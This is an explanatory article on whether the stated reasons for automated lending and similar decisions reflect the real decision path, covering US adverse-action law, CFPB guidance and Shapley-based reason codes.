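# Are the reasons given for AI decisions in credit, insurance claims and healthcare the real ones?

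## What it means for a stated reason to be the real one

Banks, insurers and hospitals use software to decide, or help decide, whom to lend to, which claims to pay and which treatment to recommend. When a decision goes against someone, law or professional practice often entitles them to a reason. In many systems, one component makes the decision and another component, or sometimes a clerk with a checklist, supplies the reason afterwards, so the stated reason may not be what led to the decision.

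Suppose a woman who earns $4,000 a month before tax applies for a car loan. With the new loan, her monthly debt payments would be $1,920, or 48% of her income. The lender's software refuses her application because it rejects any in which this share, the debt-to-income ratio, exceeds 45%. The lender also requires at least twelve months in the current job, and she meets that requirement with fourteen. But the refusal letter gives a short job history as the reason.

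She will probably believe it, since fourteen months is not long. She may well stay in the job for another year, apply again with the same debts and get the same refusal. If she had known the real reason, she could have borrowed a little less to bring her monthly payments down by $120 and meet the limit.

The *decision path* is the set of inputs, rules, model computations and human steps that produced the outcome. Here it consists of two amounts, one division and one threshold. The sentence in the letter came from somewhere else, perhaps a template that someone set up years ago. An explanation is *faithful* if it names what drove the decision, with the right direction of influence, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. The explanation she received is plausible but not faithful.

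This mistake is easy to make. *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a set of sample letters from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, lists "Length of employment" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income" two tick-boxes apart. Under the appendix, ticking the closest box is not enough if it doesn't name the factor the lender used.

Later writers cite the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations in the form Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave it in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, though they credit both terms to earlier work. In their example, a judge sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. Jacovi and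 Goldberg also argue that nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one. A lender that asks customers whether its decision letters make sense is therefore measuring only plausibility.

Official guidance makes the same distinction. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, set out separate principles that users should be able to understand an explanation and that it should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate explanations, adds completeness as a further property. A letter can be true and still leave out most of how the decision was reached. Several laws allow some omission by requiring only the *principal reasons*, the main factors behind an *adverse decision*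 (a refusal, reduction, termination or worse terms).

### What a faithful reason has to report

When fixed rules make the decision, as in the example, a faithful reason gives the rule that fired, its threshold and the applicant's value. Anyone with access to the software can check the reason by changing one input at a time. Lowering 48% to 44% should turn the refusal into an approval, but adding five years to the job history should not.

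Many lenders use a statistical model that combines *features*, such as income or the number of recent credit inquiries, into one score, and they refuse everyone below a cutoff. Suppose our applicant scores 612 and the cutoff is 620. She is refused because of the combined score, not any single feature. Her debt ratio may have lowered her score by 30 points and her short job history by 5, while a clean payment record raised it by 40. "Short job history" would then be a true statement about the score but a poor reason for the refusal, since 5 more points would still leave her below the cutoff. A faithful reason has to name the features that lowered her score most. Measuring those effects requires a starting point, which comes from a *reference group*, the applicants with whom she is compared. The CFPB's sample letter for scored applications includes this comparison when it lists why the applicant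 did not score well "compared with other applicants".

A *large language model* (LLM), a model trained on text that produces text in reply to a prompt, can also take the whole file as input and return "approve" or "refuse". There is then no rule or table of points to quote. The answer may have depended on a phrase in the file, on the lender's instructions in the prompt, or on associations from training that have little to do with this applicant. A faithful reason would have to report which of these made a difference. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, describes two tests for any cited factor. The factor is necessary if the output changes when only that factor changes, and sufficient if the output stays the same when that factor remains and the other changeable information is removed. In the rule-based case, the debt ratio passes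 both tests and the job history fails both. With LLMs, the two tests can give different results. In the study, the factor whose change most often altered the output was not always the one that best preserved it when kept on its own.

Asking a model to explain its decision can change the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested LLMs on risky choices, asking for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or full mathematical reasoning. It found that some models' choices shifted with the request, while those of others, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, stayed stable. A lender that lets a model decide first and asks for reasons in a second run may therefore, with some models, get an explanation of a different decision.

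A person often signs off on an algorithm's output, so a faithful reason has to cover what the software recommended and why, as well as what the person added. If a loan officer confirms two hundred refusals in an afternoon without opening a file, the reasons come entirely from the software. If the officer refused because of something the applicant mentioned on the phone, the score's features do not explain the refusal, even if they fit it well. Having an LLM write up the officer's reasoning does not help by itself. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), a position paper about models of human choice, points out that predicting people's choices and writing coherent rationales for them are both weaker achievements than identifying what produced those choices.

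### Consistency and traceability

An explanation is *consistent* if it stays the same when someone reruns the case or changes only irrelevant details. The word covers three distinct exercises.

The simplest check is to rerun the same file through the same system and see whether the stated reason changes. A template passes, but an explanation that involves random sampling may not. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) show this in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* with an applicant they call Alice. A credit model refuses her, and a standard program computes which features mattered most. On one run, the top three are the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration. On another run, with the same model, application and refusal, they are her savings, the status of her checking account and her credit history.

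One can also test an explanation by changing details that should not matter, such as the order of the pages or the format of a telephone number. But it is hard to know which details do not affect the decision. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that removing a comma can change an LLM's output. If removing a comma reverses a refusal, the comma affected the decision, even though it should not have, and a faithful explanation would have to mention it. The change tests the explanation only when the decision stays the same and the stated reason changes.

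The remaining exercise replaces the model with another that is about as accurate. There are usually many such models for any prediction task, and *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) uses the established name for them, the Rashomon set. Earlier studies collected in *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) found that explanations of these models often conflict about which features mattered, and that advice drawn from one model can become invalid once the lender installs another. A changed reason does not prove either explanation wrong. One model may really rely on debt and its replacement on job history, and each letter would then be faithful to its own model. But the applicant learns that her reason depended on which of several equally good models the lender happened to pick. Hwang and colleagues compared the disagreement caused by retraining the model with that caused by rerunning the explanation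 program, and found that retraining generally mattered more on small datasets and rerunning more on large ones.

An explanation is *traceable* if someone can match each of its statements to a stored record of the decision. For the car loan, the record would contain the two amounts, the computed 48%, the version of the rule in force that day, and the table the software used to turn a triggered rule into a sentence.

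A stated reason can be consistent, faithful or traceable without having the other two properties. If the lender's programmer attached the job-history sentence to every refusal and the lender kept no logs, the same sentence would come out even if one reran the application, reformatted it or swapped the model. The reason would be consistent but wrong, and no record would expose the error. If an LLM drafted the letter from the application alone, it might correctly pick the debt ratio on one run and pick the job history on the next. The first letter would be faithful only by luck, and no record would connect its reason with the rule. If clerks ticked the boxes by hand, the system might store every tick with a name, a time and the page of the file that the clerk had open. The applicant's letter could then be traced to a particular clerk and a page showing fourteen months, but the reason would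 still be unfaithful, and a colleague with the same file would have ticked something else. In this case, an auditor who compared the clerk's tick with the log of the rule that fired would find the error, which is the main use of traceability.

Consistent explanations can still be unfaithful, though in practice it is tempting to substitute consistency for faithfulness because anyone can measure it without knowing how the system works. Pawar and colleagues had eight LLMs match clients of a financial adviser to one of thirteen advisers and name the three client features that counted most. In a preliminary comparison of prompts, giving the models a fixed list of feature names cut the share of positions that changed between repeated queries from about 93% to about 24%. Yet in the main test, which used that format, some uncited feature outscored the weakest cited one on necessity in 57.6% of responses.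 The figure was 25.8% in a second task, rating the risk of prompts, where there were at most four features to choose from instead of eighteen. The clients were synthetic, and on average the cited three scored about as well as the best uncited three, so the explanations were far from worthless, but they did not reliably list the top three features as they were supposed to.

*When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a similar gap for answers rather than reasons. LLMs that selected genes from statistical results chose nearly the same genes on every run, but some selections had no overlap with the reference analysis.

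### Three families of explanation

*Feature attribution* divides a model's output among its features, as with the 30 points lost to debt and the 5 lost to job history. It suits scores, where many features each contribute a little. The best-known methods belong to the SHAP family, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Alice's two lists came from this family. An applicant can learn from an attribution what weighed on her score, but the attribution alone doesn't show what change would have been enough.

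A *counterfactual* states how the outcome would differ if an input were changed. For example, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's payments had been $120 lower. The applicant can act on a counterfactual, and anyone with access to the system can check it by running the altered case. There is usually more than one, since an extra $267 a month in income would also have brought her under 45%, and the calculation doesn't determine which version the letter should offer. Counterfactuals also provide a minimum standard for other kinds of reasons, *recourse validity*, which requires that some change to what an explanation cites could reverse the decision. The job-history letter fails this standard because no length of service would have helped. When the decision-maker is an LLM, its own counterfactuals are a weak guide. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds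 them unreliable and raises the possibility that a model may have no stable boundary between yes and no, in which case no counterfactual about its decision could be accurate.

The newest family is text written by an LLM, which can be either a *self-explanation*, where the model gives a reason for its own decision, or a *generated narrative*, where it explains a decision made by another system. An auditor can compare a narrative with the other system's log or attributions, but a self-explanation has no such log. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-explanation as a story composed after the fact, not a verifiable record of the computation.

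Self-explanations can still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 LLMs short descriptions of patients, employees, earners and others, and collected a yes-or-no answer with an explanation for each. Five other models then predicted how each LLM would answer a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation. Seeing the explanation closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. Self-explanations also helped more than explanations by outside models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an observer lacks. But between 5% and 15% of self-explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues distrust tests that alter inputs, because an LLM may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training,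 though they grant that if the answer stays the same when its supposed grounds are removed, that counts against the explanation. The result from Mayne and colleagues seems good enough to justify using self-explanations to study a model over many cases, but it is much less reassuring for a single applicant, who cannot tell whether the explanation in her letter is misleading.

### Who needs reasons, and for what

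The person affected wants to correct a mistake, contest the decision or do better next time. All of these depend on a faithful explanation because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues rightly say, nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. They add that a faithful explanation may be too technical to act on, so plausibility, or at least readability, still matters.

A clinician or loan officer needs the reason before the decision is final, to judge whether to follow the software in this case. An outdated salary or a mistyped laboratory value is easy to catch if the explanation shows that the output depends on it. A doctor may also spot faulty reasoning in medical language that would impress a layman, but a medically sound explanation can still fail to give the software's real reason.

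Auditors can learn little from a single letter, but with a thousand they can check whether the same sentence appears regardless of what each file contains. With stored records, they can also compare the sentences with the decisions. A court has to establish what happened in one past case, perhaps years later. By then the lender may have replaced the model, and without a record of the old one, rerunning the case can only explain what the new model would do.

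## The letter a refused borrower receives in the United States

The letter in the car-loan example would break American law. In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, to make lenders explain their refusals. The CFPB's Regulation B sets out how they must do it. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), CFPB guidance on complex algorithms, quotes Congress and the courts on the purpose of this duty. Explanations are meant to make discrimination harder and to help applicants improve their finances or correct mistakes in their files, and a wrong reason serves neither aim.

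The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. It can arise before a formal application, because looking at someone's details and telling her she would not be approved for a mortgage counts as a refusal. A lender has 30 days to respond once it has the information it normally uses, and it may either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them.

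### What counts as a reason

Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, including the principal ones. It is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or policies, or that she did not reach the qualifying score. These statements may be true, but an applicant who scored 612 against a cutoff of 620 learns almost nothing from being told that she missed the qualifying score.

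The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary printed with the regulation, also requires that the stated reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". How this requirement applies depends on how the lender makes its decisions.

Some lenders refuse automatically when they find a particular fact, such as a bankruptcy, and they must then disclose that fact. The 45% limit in the car-loan example works the same way, so the letter has to give the debt ratio.

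When a person makes the decision, the reasons must come from the parts of the record that this person actually reviewed. If the lender bases the decision on a score, the reasons must come from the factors in the score, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender must give the true reason even if it sounds odd, and may not replace it with a more plausible one. The commentary gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose although the applicant may not see what her car has to do with repaying a debt.

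Many lenders combine a score with a human review, and a lawful refusal letter must take its reasons from the step or steps that led to the refusal. If the applicant fails the score, the reasons come from the score. If she passes it and a loan officer then refuses her, they come from the officer's review, even if the score used some of the same factors. If her score falls in a gray band, where it neither approves nor refuses her, and an officer then refuses her, the letter must give reasons from both stages.

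Under the CFPB commentary, a lender also can't give "incomplete application" as the reason if it had enough information to decide and refused the application on its merits, even if other information was missing. When several lenders refuse someone through one intermediary, a letter that states their reasons must identify which lender gave each reason. A lender is not liable for the intermediary's mistakes if it supplied accurate information in time and kept reasonable procedures to prevent such mistakes.

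### The credit score comes with its own list

The same letter often contains another list of factors because of a different statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). A lender must tell the borrower if it relied on information from outside the application and its own files. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries.

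An applicant could easily mistake these key factors for the reasons she was refused. Suppose the car-loan lender also checked her credit score and considered it good enough at 690, and the company that calculated the score listed "too many recent inquiries" as the main factor lowering it. That factor accurately explains her score, but the lender refused her because of her debt ratio, so she would be no closer to getting the loan if she stopped applying for credit cards for a year.

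The CFPB commentary states that disclosing the key factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, and neither does saying that the lender obtained and used a credit report. If the lender refused the application because the report showed overdue debts, the letter has to say so.

A refused borrower's rights also depend on how the lender obtained its information, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) shows with the example of rental history. If the rental record came in a consumer report, the lender has to name the company that supplied it, so the borrower at least knows where to complain about a wrong entry.

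### Choosing the principal reasons

A score may use dozens of factors, and most applicants do worse than average on several of them. Regulation B does not require a specific number of reasons, though the CFPB commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender therefore needs a way to rank the factors.

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing which factors to give as reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and picks the factors on which she fell furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

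Suppose the lender compares our scored applicant with people who only just passed. They received an average of 90 points for their debt ratios and she received 60, a shortfall of 30. For job history they averaged 45 and she received 40, a shortfall of 5. She received more points than they did for her payment record, so it can't be a reason for the refusal. Debt therefore ranks well above job history, and anyone with the table of points can check the subtraction. Comparing her with all applicants instead would change the averages and could change the ranking.

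Lenders may use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either of these two. The commentary doesn't specify how similar the results must be, or whether they must be similar for every applicant or only for most. This hardly matters for a lender with an ordinary scorecard, which can use one of the two methods described.

The commentary also does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so a lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence." Few people would misread that reason, but "number of credit accounts" could mean too many or too few, and an applicant who guesses wrong may make her position worse.

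### When the model is not a scorecard

These methods assume that each factor has its own score. This is true of a traditional scorecard, which adds up the points for each factor, so the points for debt don't depend on anything else in the file. In many machine-learning models, however, the effect of one input can depend on the value of another.

In a hypothetical model, a high debt ratio alone lowers the score by 10 points and a short job history alone lowers it by 5, but the two together lower it by 40. If the lender takes an applicant with both, replaces her debt ratio with a typical value and reruns the model, her score rises by 35 points. Replacing her job history as well adds the remaining 5. If the lender starts with job history instead, that change adds 30 points and the debt ratio adds only 10. Whichever factor the lender replaces first therefore counts as the main reason for her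 low score.

So the lender has to adopt a convention for dividing the 40 points before it can rank the factors. Feature attribution methods supply such conventions, but it is hard to tell whether their results are "substantially similar" to those of the commentary's two methods, because the commentary's methods need a separate score for each factor and this model doesn't produce one.

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. It reads ECOA and Regulation B as applying equally to every technology, so a lender may not use a complex algorithm if it then can't give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB doesn't accept a lender's failure to understand its own methods as a defense.

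The CFPB did not ban machine learning, and it accepted in an endnote that some lenders might rely on explanations computed after the decision. But it pointed out that such explanations only approximate the model, that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, and that validation may be impossible with less interpretable models.

The circular does not describe what validation would involve. A lender would have to run its explanation program more than once to notice a problem like Alice's two conflicting lists. To find out whether a list that stayed the same was accurate, the lender would have to change the listed factors and see whether the model's output changed.

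Circular 2023-03 concerned the proper use of the sample tick-box forms in Appendix C. The forms appeal to lenders because, under the appendix, using them properly satisfies the duty to give reasons. But as the CFPB had already noted in the earlier circular, the forms are only illustrations, and a lender whose usual reasons are missing from the checklist should add or substitute its own. Lenders whose models use unusual data need to do this most, since a checklist of familiar factors may have no box close to their actual reasons.

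### What the 2025 withdrawal changed

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. The count comes from the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives general reasons for withdrawing the two circulars. The Bureau would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. It was also cutting back its enforcement to what statutes require, and it did not think lenders or consumers had come to rely on documents that were never binding. The Bureau complained that many guidance documents had departed from the text of the statutes, but its examples concern fees for account information and advances on wages, and it did not specifically criticize either circular.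 It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but told its staff not to enforce or rely on the documents during the review.

The ECOA statute and Regulation B are binding law, and withdrawing guidance cannot repeal them. The list of withdrawn documents does not include the official commentary or Appendix C. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules, still showed the sample forms and the sentence about their proper use in a copy last checked for updates on August 24, 2026.

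Most of the important requirements in the circulars therefore still apply, because they come from other texts. Appendix C bars lenders from simply checking the closest reason on the sample form when it isn't the real one, and the commentary requires them to describe the factors actually scored. The withdrawal removed three conclusions the Bureau had drawn from these texts: that lenders may not use a model they can't explain accurately, that not understanding a model is no defense, and that lenders must validate approximate explanations. A court could still draw the first two from the regulation, which has no exception for complicated technology. The third has less support, because it appeared only in an endnote and the commentary has no equivalent.

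Consumer lawyers intend to keep using the documents. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) published advice on citing them in litigation, and in its library entry for the CFPB notice it stresses that the Bureau did not dispute their content. That is fair for these two circulars, but the entry leaves out the notice's general complaint about guidance that strays from the statutes, which a lender's lawyer would quote in reply.

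The withdrawal probably most affects who checks the letters. The CFPB justified doing less itself by pointing out that state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and the banking regulators share much of its authority. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has since given its examiners a framework. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework covers whether an AI output can be traced to a rationale good enough for a refusal letter.

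Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, raised related concerns in a speech on AI in Milan on November 16, 2026 (Barr, 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*). CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* quotes him as saying that developers struggle to make their models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable". He also wanted to reduce the risk that AI reinforces biases in consumer lending.

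Explainable and replicable models would make accurate letters easier to write. But Barr was speaking mainly about financial stability, including trading algorithms and bank runs, and for himself rather than the Federal Reserve Board, as Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reported. His remarks indicate what concerns one senior official, but they place no new duty on lenders.

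### Does the law require faithful reasons?

On a plain reading, the law requires the letter to give the lender's real reasons. The CFPB commentary requires lenders to disclose the "actual reasons", forbids them to omit a principal one, and requires them to name the true factor even when the applicant won't understand its relevance. The law's purposes support the same reading, because an applicant can't correct a mistake in her file if the letter directs her to a different part of it, and a lender that could choose any respectable reason could easily hide a discriminatory one.

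A lender might reply that the law requires only a reasonable method of selecting reasons. The commentary approves two methods that can give different principal reasons for the same applicant, and it allows others that produce similar results. On this argument, two letters with different principal reasons can both be lawful, so the law can't require the one true explanation, and a lender complies if it adopts a recognized method and applies it to everyone.

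Lenders have some choice in the reasons they give, but less than the reply suggests. For a scorecard, both approved methods start from the points the system actually awarded. The lender may choose whom to compare the applicant with, and that can change which shortfall is largest, but each shortfall still reflects how the model scored her. A method that named a factor outside the score would violate the commentary, however carefully the lender had documented it. Where one fixed rule produced the refusal, the lender has no such choice and must name the factor in the rule.

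The reply is stronger for complex models. In the example of the 40 points, the lender has to choose how to divide the effect as well as whom to compare the applicant with, and the commentary gives no guidance on dividing it. A lender could pick a well-known attribution method, never test it against the model, and defend its letters by saying the method is standard. This would have been a weak defense under the circular's endnote, but an applicant now has to rely on the requirement that reasons "accurately describe" the factors scored. The applicant still seems to have the better argument, because a lender's freedom to choose how it selects reasons doesn't excuse it from being right about the model. But a court would have to decide how much testing accuracy requires.

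A letter can meet the legal standard without being a faithful explanation as defined earlier, because it need not give the direction of influence. It also need not include a counterfactual. The car-loan lender could comply by ticking "Excessive obligations in relation to income", without mentioning the 45% limit or that the applicant missed approval by $120 a month.

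## How reasons are computed from a credit-scoring model

A lender that decides by score usually finds its reasons in four steps. It chooses a reference group, calculates how much each feature contributed to the difference between the applicant's score and the group's, ranks the contributions that counted against the applicant, and matches the largest to standard phrases called *reason codes*.

The steps are easiest to follow on a traditional scorecard, which is a lookup table. In an example from the software company MathWorks, the table assigns different points to each of five age bands but the same points to tenants and homeowners.

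### Choosing whom to compare her with

Suppose a scorecard has three factors, and a refused applicant earned 20 points for card utilization (the share of her credit limits she has used), 25 for recent credit inquiries and 15 for the length of her credit history. Under the CFPB commentary, the lender may compare her with all applicants or with those who scored just above the cutoff.

| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average just above the cutoff | Shortfall |
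|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilization | 20 | 30 | 10 | 42 | 22 |
| Inquiries | 25 | 45 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Length of history | 15 | 30 | 15 | 28 | 13 |

One applicant did worst on inquiries when compared with all applicants, but worst on utilization when compared with people who barely passed. The results differ because people who barely pass at this lender use much less of their credit than applicants in general, but apply for new credit a little more often.

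Both possible letters describe the scorecard accurately, but if the letter gives only one reason, the applicant will either stop applying for cards or pay down the ones she has, depending on which group the lender picked. Giving two reasons would help her somewhat, because both letters would then mention inquiries.

Some lenders instead measure the applicant against the best possible score on each factor. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, call this method, "points below maximum", an industry standard. They work for Equifax, which sells credit scores, so they have a commercial interest. If our scorecard offered at most 60 points for utilization, 50 for inquiries and 70 for history, the applicant's shortfalls would be 40, 25 and 55, and history would become the top reason. The method tends to pick the factors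 that carry the most points, because most people are far from the maximum on them. It isn't one of the commentary's two methods, and a lender would struggle to call its result for this applicant "substantially similar" to the result of either.

### The Shapley value

Subtraction no longer works when factors interact. In the earlier example, a high debt ratio alone lowered the score by 10 points, a short job history alone by 5, and the two together by 40.

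The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a problem of this kind in the early 1950s: how to divide a team's winnings when its members may win more together than they would separately. Under his rule, the members join one at a time, and each member's share is the amount she adds on joining, averaged over every possible order. In the credit model, the debt ratio adds 10 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, so its share is 22.5. Job history adds 5 or 30, so its share is 17.5, and the two shares add up to 40.

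For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *S* ∪ {*i*} is *S* with *i* added. Σ means adding up the results for all such groups, including the empty one. To find *v*(*S*), the lender takes a reference applicant's record, replaces the features in *S* with the refused applicant's values, and notes how much worse the score becomes. The square bracket is therefore the change in *v* when *i* is added to *S*. An exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1, with 0! counting as 1. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two features,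 both fractions are ½, and the debt ratio gets ½(10 − 0) + ½(40 − 5) = 22.5.

Shapley's rule is attractive because it is the only one that meets four conditions, according to a theorem restated in *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019). The shares must add up to the total, a feature that never changes the result must get nothing, two interchangeable features must get equal shares, and the shares for a sum of two models must be the sums of the shares for each. On a scorecard, the rule gives the same answer as subtraction, because a factor adds the same points regardless of the order in which factors are added.

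A lender might prefer to reset one feature at a time to a normal value and measure how much the score rises. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025) warns against this shortcut. Zest AI sells Shapley-based tools to lenders, so it has as much of a stake as Equifax, but it is right on this point. Suppose two features record the same missed payment, and the model subtracts 30 points if either looks bad. Resetting only one leaves the score unchanged, so neither feature seems to matter. The Shapley method attributes 15 of the lost points to each feature.

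The drawback of this method is that it requires a lot of computation. Six groups of features require 64 runs of the model for each reference applicant, and thirty separate features would require more than a billion. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, which has grown into a family of programs. Some estimate Shapley values from a sample of the combinations. Others work on models built from decision trees and use the trees' structure to compute the values quickly. Sampling can make a program give the same applicant different reasons on different runs, as it did for Alice.

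### The reference group again

A Shapley calculation switches features to the applicant's values one at a time, and it needs stand-in values for the features it has not yet switched. A program can take these from one fixed record, draw them at random from other applicants, or draw them only from applicants who match this one on the features already switched. Merrill and colleagues point out that Shapley's theorem takes the function *v*, which depends on these stand-in values, as given, so the same model can have many different sets of Shapley values. Their company, ZestFinance (now Zest AI), proposed a method that moves in a straight line from one applicant's record to another's and credits each feature with the score changes it causes along the way. They prove that it is the only method that satisfies a longer list of conditions than Shapley's, but the lender still has to choose the reference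 record where the line starts.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) demonstrates the whole procedure for credit cards. Its model approves anyone whose predicted chance of default is 25% or less. The reference is an artificial applicant with the 75th-percentile value of each predictor. For one refused applicant, credit age accounted for about 60% of the gap and inquiries over the past 12 months for about 31%. Inquiries over 24 months accounted for little, possibly only because they overlap with the 12-month count, so the paper treated such related variables jointly. The final reasons were credit age and inquiries, with credit age mattering much more.

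In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) used a simulation to test how much the choice of reference matters in a model of this kind. They generated artificial credit files, trained a model that adds up many small decision trees, and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then explained 400 refusals in each of five repetitions, comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. In one version they picked the 50 at random from everyone who had narrowly passed, and in the other they picked the people in that group whom the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant. Switching between the two versions changed the top reason for 32% of refused applicants.

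Because the files were artificial, Sudjianto and Burakov could also replace the trained model with the exact formula that had generated the defaults. When they did this and kept the same reference applicants, the top reason stayed the same in 93% of cases. The choice of reference group therefore affected the reasons far more than the model's errors did.

Sudjianto and Burakov compared one refused applicant with two groups of people who had just passed, one chosen at random and one chosen for similarity to her. She had an account more than 90 days overdue and had used 53% of a $30,809 card limit. Only about half of the random group had ever been late, but on average they used as much of their credit as she did, so late payment was the top reason and card debt counted very slightly in her favor. Everyone in the similar group had also been late, but they used only 27% of their credit on average,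 so card debt became the top reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. Both groups fit the narrower of the commentary's two methods, so a lender following that method could give either reason, depending on which group it chose.

Comparing an applicant with a similar group seems better for advice, because it shows her how people with records like hers were approved. But it can hide the worst thing in her file, because everyone in the group shares it. A random group is more useful to a late payer who wants to know whether the lender has wrongly recorded a missed payment.

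The lender normally names the few factors with the largest contributions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that this rule is equivalent to rating each possible letter on a particular measure of faithfulness, based on how the score falls as more or fewer of the factors named in the letter are replaced. Someone who cares about getting approved might want a different measure.

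Suppose an applicant has high credit utilization, many inquiries and a short credit history. The model subtracts 14 points for the short history and 30 for the combination of high utilization and many inquiries, but nothing for either of those alone. The Shapley values are 15 for utilization, 15 for inquiries and 14 for history, so a letter with two reasons lists utilization and inquiries. Fixing both would restore 30 points. Fixing utilization and history would restore 44, because removing either condition removes the whole 30-point penalty. An applicant who missed the cutoff by 40 points could therefore get the loan by fixing utilization and history, but not by fixing the two reasons in the letter.

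### From numbers to phrases

Applicants never see the contributions themselves. A patent application for adverse-action reports describes the usual arrangement, in which each input variable has a reason code. According to *SHAP in Practice*, a chapter of an online textbook, the wording can be "delinquent past credit obligations" but can't refer to "engineered feature 37".

Lenders often use one phrase as the reason for several variables, and this can change how the reasons rank. Suppose an applicant loses 12 points for inquiries over 12 months, 11 for inquiries over 24 months and 18 for utilization. Utilization ranks first if the lender ranks single variables, but if it puts both inquiry counts under "too many inquiries", that reason ranks first with 23 points. Adding the points is valid on a scorecard. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that in a model with interactions, the Shapley value of a group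 doesn't generally equal the sum of its members' values, so the lender has to group the variables before calculating Shapley values. Grouping can also hide what the applicant needs to know. In their study, credit limit, balance and utilization form one group, and a large contribution from it doesn't show whether the applicant owes too much or has too low a limit.

Some inputs to a credit-scoring model are the results of earlier decisions. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) computed attributions for a loan model with 17 features. An applicant's previous default ranked only sixteenth on average, while the lender's own loan grade, which already took credit history into account, ranked second. The attributions were a fair account of the loan model, but a letter based on them would be unlikely to mention previous defaults. If it cited the loan grade, the applicant would learn little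 more than that she fell short of an internal standard. To give a faithful reason, the lender would have to explain the grade too.

### Log odds or the final score

Scorecard points follow the log odds, the logarithm of the odds that a customer repays. In the MathWorks example, 500 points stand for odds of 2 to 1, and every 50 points added double the odds. A rise from 500 to 550 therefore lowers the chance of default from 33% to 20%, but a rise from 700 to 750 lowers it only from 3% to 1.5%. A lender can divide up the gap in points, in the probability of default, or in the applicant's rank among all applicants, and the order of the reasons may depend on which measure it uses.

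The order of the reasons can't change if the model simply adds up points and the lender uses a single reference applicant. Suppose utilization lowered the refused applicant's score more than inquiries did. Switching utilization from the reference applicant's value to hers will then lower the score more than switching inquiries would, whichever other features have already been switched. A lower score always means a higher chance of default, so utilization also raises the chance of default more in every comparison that enters the Shapley average.

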